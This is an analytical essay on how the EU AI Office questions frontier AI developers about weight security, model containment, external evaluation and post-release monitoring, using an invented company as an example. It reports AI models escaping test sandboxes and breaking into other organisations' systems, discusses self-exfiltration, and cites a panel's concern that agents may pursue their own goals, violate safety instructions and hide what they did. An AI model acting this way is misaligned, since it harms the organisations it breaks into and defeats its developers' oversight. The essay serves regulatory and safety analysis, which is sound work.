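Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Its size had apparently changed little by late September, when the New York Times reported that it had only about 40 people and that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

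Forty people can read the replies from 30 companies, especially if other units handle the copyright answers. Evaluating even a few of the most advanced models would take far more work. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the Commission can hire independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. But in assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know most about testing these models have worked for the companies that make them.

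## Questions on security: protecting models from theft and keeping them contained

The AI Office's security questions covered theft, meaning copying a model without permission, and containment, meaning keeping a model inside the computing environment where its developer runs it. Theft clearly falls under the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d). Containment fits better under the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b), although the two duties overlap.

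### What the AI Office asked

Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission wanted to be sure developers had good cybersecurity and had physically protected the infrastructure behind their models. The main concern was how they prevent humans or AI from stealing a model.

A thief would want the weights because the developer can't control a stolen copy any more than an openly released one. The files are also easy to carry. The large model at Tamarack, the invented company, has 400 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

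The idea of AI stealing a model is less clear. Nemko took Virkkunen to mean theft by other AI systems, which would include an attacker's hacking tools. But the remark could also cover self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a place its developer doesn't control.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel about the first requests on 9 October. She said their security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

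This question was probably in the August letters, since Virkkunen was talking about the first requests, but Euractiv's August article does not mention it, so it may not have been prominent. The Commission's emphasis had shifted by October. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. The October meeting was about "incidents of loss of control of models", according to the European Commission, so Virkkunen had good reason to bring up containment there.

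In later, more pointed requests, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether this affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result (European Commission).

### How theft differs from a containment failure

Developers often test powerful models in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Three simple cases show how theft and containment come apart:

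- A hacker or a disgruntled employee copies the weights. This is theft, and the model itself does nothing.
- A model under test gets out of its sandbox and breaks into another organisation's computers, but its weights stay where they were. Containment has failed, but nobody has stolen the model. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July were break-ins of this kind.
- A model copies its own weights to an outside server. This is both.

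Theft and containment also need different defences. Encrypting stored weights and vetting employees make theft harder, but they don't stop a running model from misusing an internet connection. Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't prevent an engineer from stealing the weights on a drive.

### Article 55(1)(d), phrase by phrase

The cybersecurity duty is a single clause. The table lists what each phrase probably requires and what the AI Office would need to ask to check whether a provider complies.

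| Phrase in Article 55(1)(d) | What it probably requires | What the AI Office would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| "ensure" | Working protection, not just a policy | Results of tests and audits |
| "an adequate level" | Protection that matches the harm a stolen model could do | Which attackers the company plans for, and why |
| "cybersecurity protection" | Defences against theft, leaks, intrusion and unauthorised release | Which measures are in place |
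| "for the general-purpose AI model" | Protection of every copy of the weights, including backups | Where the copies are and who can reach them |
| "and the physical infrastructure of the model" | Protection of servers and data centres | Who can enter, and how the company checks |

Recital 115 of the Act, which explains this duty, explicitly mentions model theft, so the duty clearly covers what Virkkunen described in August. The recital mentions securing algorithms and data sets as well as weights.

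Many model providers rent their computing power, but they are still responsible for its physical security. A provider that uses someone else's data centre therefore needs evidence from the owner about locks, guards and visitors. Naming a well-known cloud company doesn't answer the question about physical infrastructure.

The Code of Practice gives the most detail on what "adequate" means. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

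### The Code's security commitment

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers security in Commitment 6 and an appendix. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, which helps explain why some of the measures are so demanding.

A signatory starts by setting a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its protections should stop. The goal must cover:

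- **Outside attackers who do not work for a state.** The Code describes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to EUR 1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.
- **Insiders.** These include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models. The Code also puts accidental leaks under this heading.
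- **Any other attackers the company expects**, given what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later.

The Code doesn't mention hostile governments here, although they are the most capable of stealing models. For the most advanced models, "other expected threat actors" should surely include them, but the Code lets the company decide. This is probably the weakest part of the commitment.

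The outside attacker described in the Code closely matches the one that Security Level 3 is meant to stop in RAND's report on securing model weights. RAND, an American research institute, sets out five levels, and the top two are meant to stop attacks by capable states. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made Level 3 the minimum in a template safety framework based on an earlier draft of the Code. The final Code does not use the Level 3 label. A company that meets only Level 3 may not be able to keep out an intelligence service.

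The appendix lists security aims and a measure that achieves each one. Some measures are ordinary office security, such as multi-factor authentication, phishing filters, rules on portable drives and regular software updates. Most of the more specialised measures protect "unreleased" parameters. This seems to mean weights that the public cannot download, even if customers already use the model through an app.

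For **storage**, the company must keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights. It must encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and decrypt them only for legitimate use, in memory that loses its data when the power is off. Copying weights to an unmanaged device must set off an alert. The Code also calls for confidential computing (hardware that shields data while a chip is working on it) "as appropriate". Only staff who need to be in the data centre may enter it, and the company must inspect the site regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

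The company must explicitly authorise each person and each piece of software that can access the weights, and check these permissions at least every six months. It must also review the software for vulnerabilities and make the weights harder to extract, for example by limiting how fast data can leave.

Speed limits work because the weights are large. At one gigabit per second, an intruder could copy Tamarack's 800 gigabytes in under two hours. At one megabit per second, it would take 74 days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing.

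The measures against insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably get access to the weights. The company must train people to recognise and report insider threats, and check its training data for signs of tampering. It must also run models in sandboxes to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration.

For **assurance**, the company must test whether these security measures work. The Code lists frequent red-teaming (having friendly experts attack its defences), rewards for outsiders who find flaws, integrity tests of staff, and a security team that responds to alerts. It requires independent outside reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, so a large company with a good security team could argue that it needs none.

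Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, as long as they justify the change to the AI Office. They can also phase measures in as a model becomes more capable.

None of the commitment applies to a model that is less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little. But it also removes the sandboxing measure, and a model outside its sandbox can do just as much damage when a better model is available for free. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption.

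### Which duty covers containment?

Containment can reasonably be treated as cybersecurity. The Code lists sandboxes among its security measures and counts AI models as possible insiders, and Virkkunen included containment in the questions on security.

But the stated aim of the Code's sandboxes is to prevent self-exfiltration, and Commitment 6 as a whole addresses theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Article 55(1)(d) similarly protects the model from outsiders, but does not obviously cover harm the model does to them. If Tamarack's model broke into a hospital's network during a test but did not exfiltrate its own weights, Tamarack might still have met the cybersecurity duty in full.

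Article 55(1)(b) fits more naturally because it covers systemic risks from a model's development and use. The Code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI words its definition of loss of control slightly differently from the Code. In its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), control is lost once people can no longer dependably "direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. "Constrain" describes containment well. Under the Code's definition, a company could argue that a model was never out of control if it left its sandbox but stopped when told to. The European Commission would probably reject that argument, since it calls the summer's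 events "loss-of-control incidents".

What the AI Office would have to prove depends on which duty it relies on. Under Article 55(1)(b), it would have to show a systemic risk, one that could significantly affect the EU market. One harmless escape would be unlikely to qualify by itself, though it could be evidence that the company had assessed the risk badly. Under Article 55(1)(d), inadequate protection is a breach even if nobody has stolen anything.

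Some incidents could breach both duties. The UN panel's immediate lesson from the OpenAI incident is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. The panel is more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Better network security would help with the neglect, but a company would also have to address the model's behaviour, which falls under Article 55(1)(b).

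Virkkunen said on 9 October that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). This claim is fairly plausible if Article 55(1)(b) covers containment, but much less so if the AI Office has to rely on the cybersecurity duty alone. It also depends on whether these duties apply to models still in testing, which is a separate dispute.

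### What companies outside the Code must show

A company that has not signed the Code can organise its security differently, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but it has to explain why its measures are adequate. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. They also warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information.

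In practice, the Code is the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory would do well to explain how it achieves each aim in the appendix, or why it doesn't need to. It could also use RAND's security levels. A general security certificate would help less, because it may contain little information about who can copy the weights.

Developers of open models can answer the questions about theft more easily. Once a company has published a model's weights, they no longer need protection from theft, and the Code's security commitment stops applying. A non-signatory can't rely on the Code's rule, but it can make the same argument under the Act. That argument doesn't cover any stronger model that the company keeps private.

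### An inadequate answer and an adequate one

Suppose the AI Office asked Tamarack how it prevents people and AI systems from copying the weights of its most capable model. The question and both answers below are illustrative.

An inadequate answer might read: "Tamarack takes security extremely seriously. We encrypt our model weights, follow industry best practice and have never had a breach." All of this could be true, but it leaves out which attackers Tamarack has prepared for, how many copies of the weights exist, who can reach them, and how Tamarack would detect a breach.

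An adequate answer would contain facts that the AI Office could check:

- **Goal:** Tamarack aims to stop well-funded criminals and insiders. It does not yet expect to stop a determined state, and it explains why it considers that risk acceptable for this model.
- **Copies:** The register lists nine copies in two rented data centres. Tamarack attaches the owner's latest security audits.
- **Access:** Software can read the weights only if two of 23 named employees approve it. Tamarack last reviewed the list in July and removed four people.
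- **Speed limit:** Tamarack caps outgoing data, so copying all the weights would take at least ten weeks.
- **Testing:** In May, an outside firm tried to steal a dummy file and succeeded, using a contractor's account. Tamarack closed that route in June, and a second attempt failed.
- **Gaps:** Some older chips do not support confidential computing. Tamarack keeps them on a separate network and will replace them in 2027.

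The successful attack in May makes this answer more credible, because it shows that someone tested the defences properly. If Tamarack reported only the second attempt, the answer could be misleading.

To answer a question about containment, Tamarack would have to explain which tests give a model access to outside systems, how staff would notice if it went beyond its permissions, and who could stop it. If Tamarack has signed the Code, it should also say whether it reassessed its safety framework after the summer. The Code requires this when serious incidents or near misses involving a company's own models, or similar models at other companies, suggest that its risks may no longer be acceptable.

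### What companies already disclose

Signatories should have much of this in writing already. Under the Code, they must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal. It must also include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

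The AI Office gets the full report, except for any redactions that national security law requires. The company publishes a summary at most, and can leave out anything that would weaken its protections or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Public documents therefore tend to describe types of protection but not their settings. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights. It said the protections were mainly meant to stop non-state attackers. It did not publish the data limit itself. That figure would help an intruder, but the AI Office would need it to judge whether the limit is effective.

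Many of the Code's measures were familiar to the industry before the Code took effect. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety and security measures with leading companies' public documents and, for most of the measures, found relevant passages from at least five companies. This makes it harder for a company to argue that the Code's approach is unreasonable, but a published commitment is weak evidence that the company has kept it.

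It is also easy to write a security policy that sounds right. METR (2025) offers a free template framework, drawn mainly from the final Code, with sample wording that any company can copy. This is useful for a small team, but it means the AI Office can't learn much from polished language and should learn more from dates, numbers and failed tests, which are much harder to copy.

### Are detailed answers a security risk?

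Providers could object that the questions make theft easier, because the AI Office may now hold detailed accounts of how several leading developers protect their weights. Confidentiality rules bind the officials who read these accounts, but wouldn't stop a hacker who got into the Commission's systems.

This concern is serious, but it applies to less of the material than it might seem. Good security should hold up even if the attacker knows how it works. A thief who knows that Tamarack needs two people to approve access would still have to get both to agree. The AI Office can also assess most protections without seeing passwords, detailed network maps or the names of the people with access.

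The objection is much stronger for weaknesses that a company has found but not yet fixed. The company can't leave such a weakness out, but it could reasonably describe it in general terms in its written reply and offer the details through a more secure route, such as an in-person meeting. The Code already provides for a "sufficiently secure channel" for Model Reports.

Some companies may face conflicting legal obligations. The Code lets signatories redact their Model Reports where national security law requires it, but Article 91 has no matching exception for requests for information. An American developer whose government had classified part of its security arrangements would have to negotiate with the AI Office about what it could disclose.

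On balance, the AI Office is right to ask for detail. If companies could refuse whenever an answer might help an attacker, those with the worst security would have the strongest grounds for refusing.

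## Questions on outside testing and on monitoring models in use

Besides security, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after its public release, Virkkunen told Euractiv in August. An external evaluator is a person or body independent of the provider that tests its model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards.

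| Subject of the questions | Duty in the Act | What the Code of Practice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access for external evaluators | Evaluate and test the model, Article 55(1)(a) | Independent evaluation before most major releases, and free access for some researchers afterwards |
| Safety recommendations from outside | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | An explanation of whether and how outside input affects decisions about a model |
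| Monitoring of use | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | Post-market monitoring, with eleven suggested methods |

### Does the Act require an external evaluator?

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", and Annex XI, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, also treats outside testing as optional. On a plain reading, a provider could do all its testing in-house and still comply if it kept good records.

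The Commission bases its case for outside testing on a different provision, Article 55(1)(b). Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, calls external evaluators a "key element" of assessing and mitigating systemic risks under that article, which doesn't mention evaluators either. The best argument for the Commission's view is that a company with a strong commercial interest in releasing a model can't adequately judge the risks alone. That is plausible for the most capable models, but the AI Office would still have to show that a particular company's assessment was inadequate. The lack of an outside tester would be evidence of this but wouldn't prove it.

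The words "state of the art" in Article 55(1)(a) could also support an argument for outside testing. If the leading developers routinely let outsiders test their models, a company that never does so may fall short of that standard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so even Meta, which rejected the Code, has allowed outside evaluation. The argument is somewhat weak, though, because the Act applies the phrase to protocols and tools, not to the people using them.

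It is still proper for the AI Office to ask about access. It needs to know how far it can trust a company's test results, which depends partly on whether anyone independent has checked them.

### When the Code expects independent evaluation

The Code goes well beyond the Act. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

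- **The model is similarly safe or safer than an earlier one.** Roughly, it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks than a model whose risks the company has already found acceptable, and the company must have no reason to expect new or greater risks.
- **The company cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

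A signatory that uses either exception has to explain why in its Model Report to the AI Office.

The exception for similarly safe models means companies don't have to commission new tests for every minor update. It rarely helps with a flagship model, because a new flagship is usually meant to be more capable than the last one.

The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could become a loophole, since few organisations can do this work well. However, the AI Office selected 20 organisations for a workshop on external evaluation in July 2026, partly for their demonstrated experience of high-quality evaluations. Some may not be available for hire, or independent of a given provider, but a large developer would still have trouble convincing the AI Office that it had looked properly and found nobody.

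### What access is enough?

A company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if they had only a few days and a chat window. The Code therefore sets out what evaluators need:

- **Access** to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible and, where appropriate, the signals inside the model as it works
- **Information** such as the model's specifications, its training data and earlier test results
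- **Time**, with at least 20 business days as a guide for most risks and methods
- **Resources**, including computing power and help from engineers

The version with few safeguards matters because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. If a model declines to help design a virus, evaluators learn that its safeguards worked that time, but not whether it could have helped someone who got around them.

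METR's (2026) test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, before the model's June release, shows how limited access affects results. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, the connection developers use to send requests to a model, with only a little additional information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

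If the AI Office asked Anthropic only whether an independent body had tested Mythos 5, Anthropic could answer yes. To judge how informative METR's test was, the Office would also have to ask what access METR had, what it requested but didn't get, and how much time it had.

The Code also provides for outside testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, evaluators should be able to see that too. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

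Expense and delay are fair objections to all this, especially for a smaller company. If Tamarack, the invented Canadian company, finished its large model in mid-May and planned to release it in early June, 20 business days of outside testing could delay the launch by a week or two, and Tamarack would also have to pay for the computing power. The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to ask the AI Office for support, and a company can reduce the delay by giving evaluators an early version while it finishes its own tests. A few weeks of testing is also a modest expense next to training a 400-billion-parameter model.

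Security is a harder problem, because every outsider with deep access could leak or steal something. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, argue that evaluators need to look inside models to find hidden risks, and examine technical safeguards that could protect both the evaluators and the company's data during remote testing. For instance, a company could let evaluators run approved tests on its own servers without letting them copy the weights. This limits theft but also gives the company some control over which tests are possible, so its answer to the AI Office should mention any tests it blocked.

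### Who is qualified and independent?

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators. It presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations at the July workshop and published a report on the discussion in October. According to the European Commission, evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing for and the skills to evaluate models. They should also be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

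The participants were broadly positive, though they asked for clarifications of the scoring system and suggested improvements to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops, so a provider can't yet use an official score to prove that its evaluator was good enough. The system is for evaluators that providers bring in. The European Commission excluded from the workshop's scope its own Scientific Panel and the experts it may appoint for its own evaluations.

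Influence can be social as well as managerial or financial. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. An evaluator could do well on the criteria in the Commission's summary and still be open to this objection.

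Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The point about authority is right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. An evaluator working by agreement has only the contract and the threat of bad publicity. The AI Office has legal powers but limited capacity to test models. By asking companies about their arrangements with evaluators, it can make some use of the evaluators' technical work without relying on their authority.

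Even a fully independent evaluator may not reach a clear verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. This is a problem for Article 55(1)(a), which depends on standardised protocols. On loss of control, the AI Office should therefore give more weight to an evaluator's evidence than to whether it approved the model.

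### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best public example of how access and secrecy affect an outside review. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers had Anthropic's internal version of the report, but not the broader access to Anthropic's systems and data that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and its feedback led only to small changes.

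On 20 October METR published its best guess, that the risk had indeed been low in July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was accurate.

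METR had much deeper access for its next assessment. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

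Anthropic could still redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

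The private material changed METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of the August report described the speed-up from AI. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it at less than double. Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible,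 but it omitted how close the estimate was to two.

Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep trade secrets out of public documents. Details of how a leading company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors, and publishing them could make the race between developers more dangerous. This doesn't justify withholding the details from the regulator, because Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. The AI Office should ask for the private version of a risk report and for the evidence that an evaluator had to leave out, since in this case the public documents gave an incomplete picture of the monitoring and of the pace of research.

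The AI Office is now studying this kind of arrangement. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 27 November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. In these evaluations, independent evaluators get employee-like access for an extended period. Possible topics include on what grounds a provider could redact or delay a report, whether evaluators should disclose what access the provider refused, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods.

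### What companies do with outside recommendations

Neither the Act nor the Code requires a company to follow outside advice. Under the Code, a signatory must describe in its safety framework whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decisions to develop or release a model. The signatory must also include any available reports from its external evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

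The AI Office's question is therefore useful because it covers practice. In May, for example, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options, and urged Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence too.

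These recommendations are specific enough for the AI Office to follow up. It could ask whether the next survey had a bigger sample and, if not, why not. A good answer from any provider would be a dated list of the main recommendations it received, with its decision on each and the reasons. Some advice will be wrong or impractical, so a list with several well-explained refusals would be more believable than one where the provider accepted everything.

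Outside review can also help before the reviewers recommend anything, because preparing for it can prompt a company to recheck its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering material for METR in August, the company found a set of transcripts its earlier search had missed. They contained a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into another organisation's systems.

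### Monitoring after release

The Act supports the monitoring questions much more strongly. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that stem from the "use" of a model, so a provider must keep assessing risks after launch. Recital 114 mentions post-market monitoring. Article 72 sets out, in more detail, a separate duty to monitor high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Under the Code, signatories monitor a released model to find out whether its risks are still acceptable and whether they need to update the Model Report. Monitoring should also turn up serious incidents, which providers have to report separately. If a company uses the model in its own products, it must monitor the model there as well. The Code gives eleven examples of methods:

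1. feedback from users
2. reporting channels, including anonymous ones
3. forms for reporting incidents
4. bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws
5. community evaluations and public leaderboards
6. regular conversations with groups that the model affects
7. searches of code repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model
8. support for independent research on the model
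9. privacy-preserving logs and analysis of what goes into the model and what comes out, including watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI output)
10. records of users breaking the rules and of what happened as a result
11. checks on things outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning

These are examples, so leaving one out does not break the Code. But for a chatbot that runs on the provider's own servers, logs are by far the most direct evidence of misuse. A provider that relied only on user feedback would learn very little about criminal use, because criminals have no reason to report themselves.

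Monitoring at this scale depends on software, and even a small error rate can produce many false flags. Suppose Tamarack's service handles 10 million conversations a day and 50 of them are serious attempts at misuse. Its filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent conversations. Each day it would catch 45 real cases, miss five, and flag about 10,000 innocent conversations. More than 99% of the flagged conversations would be harmless, so Tamarack would need a second, more careful check before taking action against anyone.

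After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic used a similar two-stage method on about 481 million transcripts from its testing and training. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. These were not conversations with customers, but the episode is a warning for monitoring in general, because Anthropic's original search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident by leaving out the set that contained it.

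The AI Office should therefore check answers about monitoring for what the system covers and how often it fails. An answer like "We monitor our models around the clock" includes neither detail. The Office would learn much more if Tamarack said that its filter checks all traffic on its own servers but none on a partner's cloud, and that the filter caught 171 of the 200 misuse attempts made in July by staff posing as criminals.

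A company's own use of its models needs monitoring too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on this, covering automated reviews after the event and measures that block actions. But internal use can begin long before release, and people disagree about how far the Act covers that period.

### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers' plans. A law that pushed companies to keep and read all these conversations would create a serious privacy problem and a tempting target for hackers. EU data protection law still applies in full, including its rule that companies collect no more personal data than they need.

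The Code does not require companies to keep everything, and the logging it suggests is "privacy-preserving". A provider could have software scan conversations as they happen, store only the ones it flags, delete the rest quickly, and remove names from the stored ones before anyone reads them. Tamarack's staff might then read a few dozen conversations a day out of 10 million.

If a company deletes unflagged conversations at once, it could not later connect harmless-looking questions that someone planning an attack had spread over several weeks and accounts. Some business customers also insist that the provider store nothing. A sensible compromise would be to keep limited data for a short, fixed period, and to keep more only where the potential harm is extreme, as with biological weapons. A provider that chose differently could defend its choice to the AI Office, but it should be able to show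 that it had considered the misuse it might fail to detect.

### Models that anyone can download

If Tamarack published the weights of its large model, anyone could run a copy on their own computers, and Tamarack would not see how they used it. Tamarack would still have every duty in Article 55.

| Method in the Code | Does it work for downloaded copies? |
|---|---|
| User feedback, reporting channels and incident forms | Partly, if people choose to contact Tamarack |
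| Bug bounties | Yes |
| Community evaluations and independent research | Yes, often better than for a closed model |
| Conversations with affected groups | Yes |
| Searches of code, malware, forums and social media | Yes, and probably the main source of evidence about misuse |
| Logs and watermarks | No logs, and users can usually remove watermarks |
| Records of rule-breaking | Only for cases that come to light |
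| Checks on things outsiders can't see | Mostly irrelevant, since outsiders can inspect the model themselves |

Tamarack could still do a lot, but it would lose its best way of detecting misuse early. The remaining methods mostly detect harm after it has happened, or misuse by people who discuss it in public.

Tamarack could recover some visibility into how its model is used through the companies that host it for others, which probably account for a large share of legitimate use. Its licence could require large hosts to report serious misuse. The licence might then no longer count as open source, but Tamarack would lose nothing under the Act, because the open-source exemption does not cover this model anyway. The requirement would do little about criminals running their own copies.

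Developers of open models can't fully meet the monitoring duty, but the Code doesn't support reading it as a ban on those models. Its monitoring methods are only examples, and it lists publishing the weights as one way to give outside evaluators access, so its drafters clearly expected some signatories to release models openly. The Act requires companies to assess and mitigate risks, but not to see every use.

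But a company that can't monitor use has to do more before release. Tamarack should assume that users will remove the safeguards, and have evaluators test a version without them. It should also leave a wider safety margin, because it could not recall the model if the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. If Tamarack later found its model inside malware, it could warn the likely victims, help security companies detect the malware and reconsider its next release, but copies of the model would still be in circulation.

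## Questions on copyright and training data

The AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules because, as Virkkunen told Euractiv, they had either not published a summary of their training content or not answered informal questions about copyright. Article 53(1)(d) requires the public summary. The copyright questions relate to a separate duty under Article 53(1)(c) to have a copyright policy, which a provider can keep private.

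A provider can meet its copyright duty and breach its duty to publish a summary of its training data, or the reverse. A company that trains an image generator only on photographs it has licensed may infringe nobody's copyright, but it still breaks the Act if it publishes no summary. Another company could publish a complete summary that makes it clear to any reader that the company ignored opt-outs.

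Virkkunen did not mention the quality of the summaries. By her criteria, a company that had published a vague summary and replied to the Commission's emails would not have received the copyright questions. The August letters were therefore mainly a check on whether companies had published a summary and replied.

### When EU law allows copying for training

Copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, Directive (EU) 2019/790, makes an exception for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse text or data for patterns, trends and other information. Companies can rely on this exception for commercial purposes if they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out.

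Rightsholders who opt out under Article 4(3) must do so expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content online. A separate exception in Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders can't opt out of it.

EU lawmakers passed the directive three years before ChatGPT came out, and people still disagree about whether "text and data mining" includes training a model that can write competing articles. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act implies that it does. It requires a provider's policy to identify and comply with opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies", and this requirement would make little sense if the exception didn't apply to training.

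The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this. The first case on generative AI and copyright to reach it is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian press publisher is suing over Google's Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, a senior adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, considered that training involves copying protected works and leaned towards the mining exception covering those copies (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

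If the judges disagreed, respecting opt-outs would no longer be enough. Providers would need a licence for nearly every protected work they train on, and most of the copyright policies the AI Office is now asking about would be out of date.

### The Code's copyright measures

The Code of Practice's Copyright chapter turns Article 53(1)(c) into five measures. A signatory commits to:

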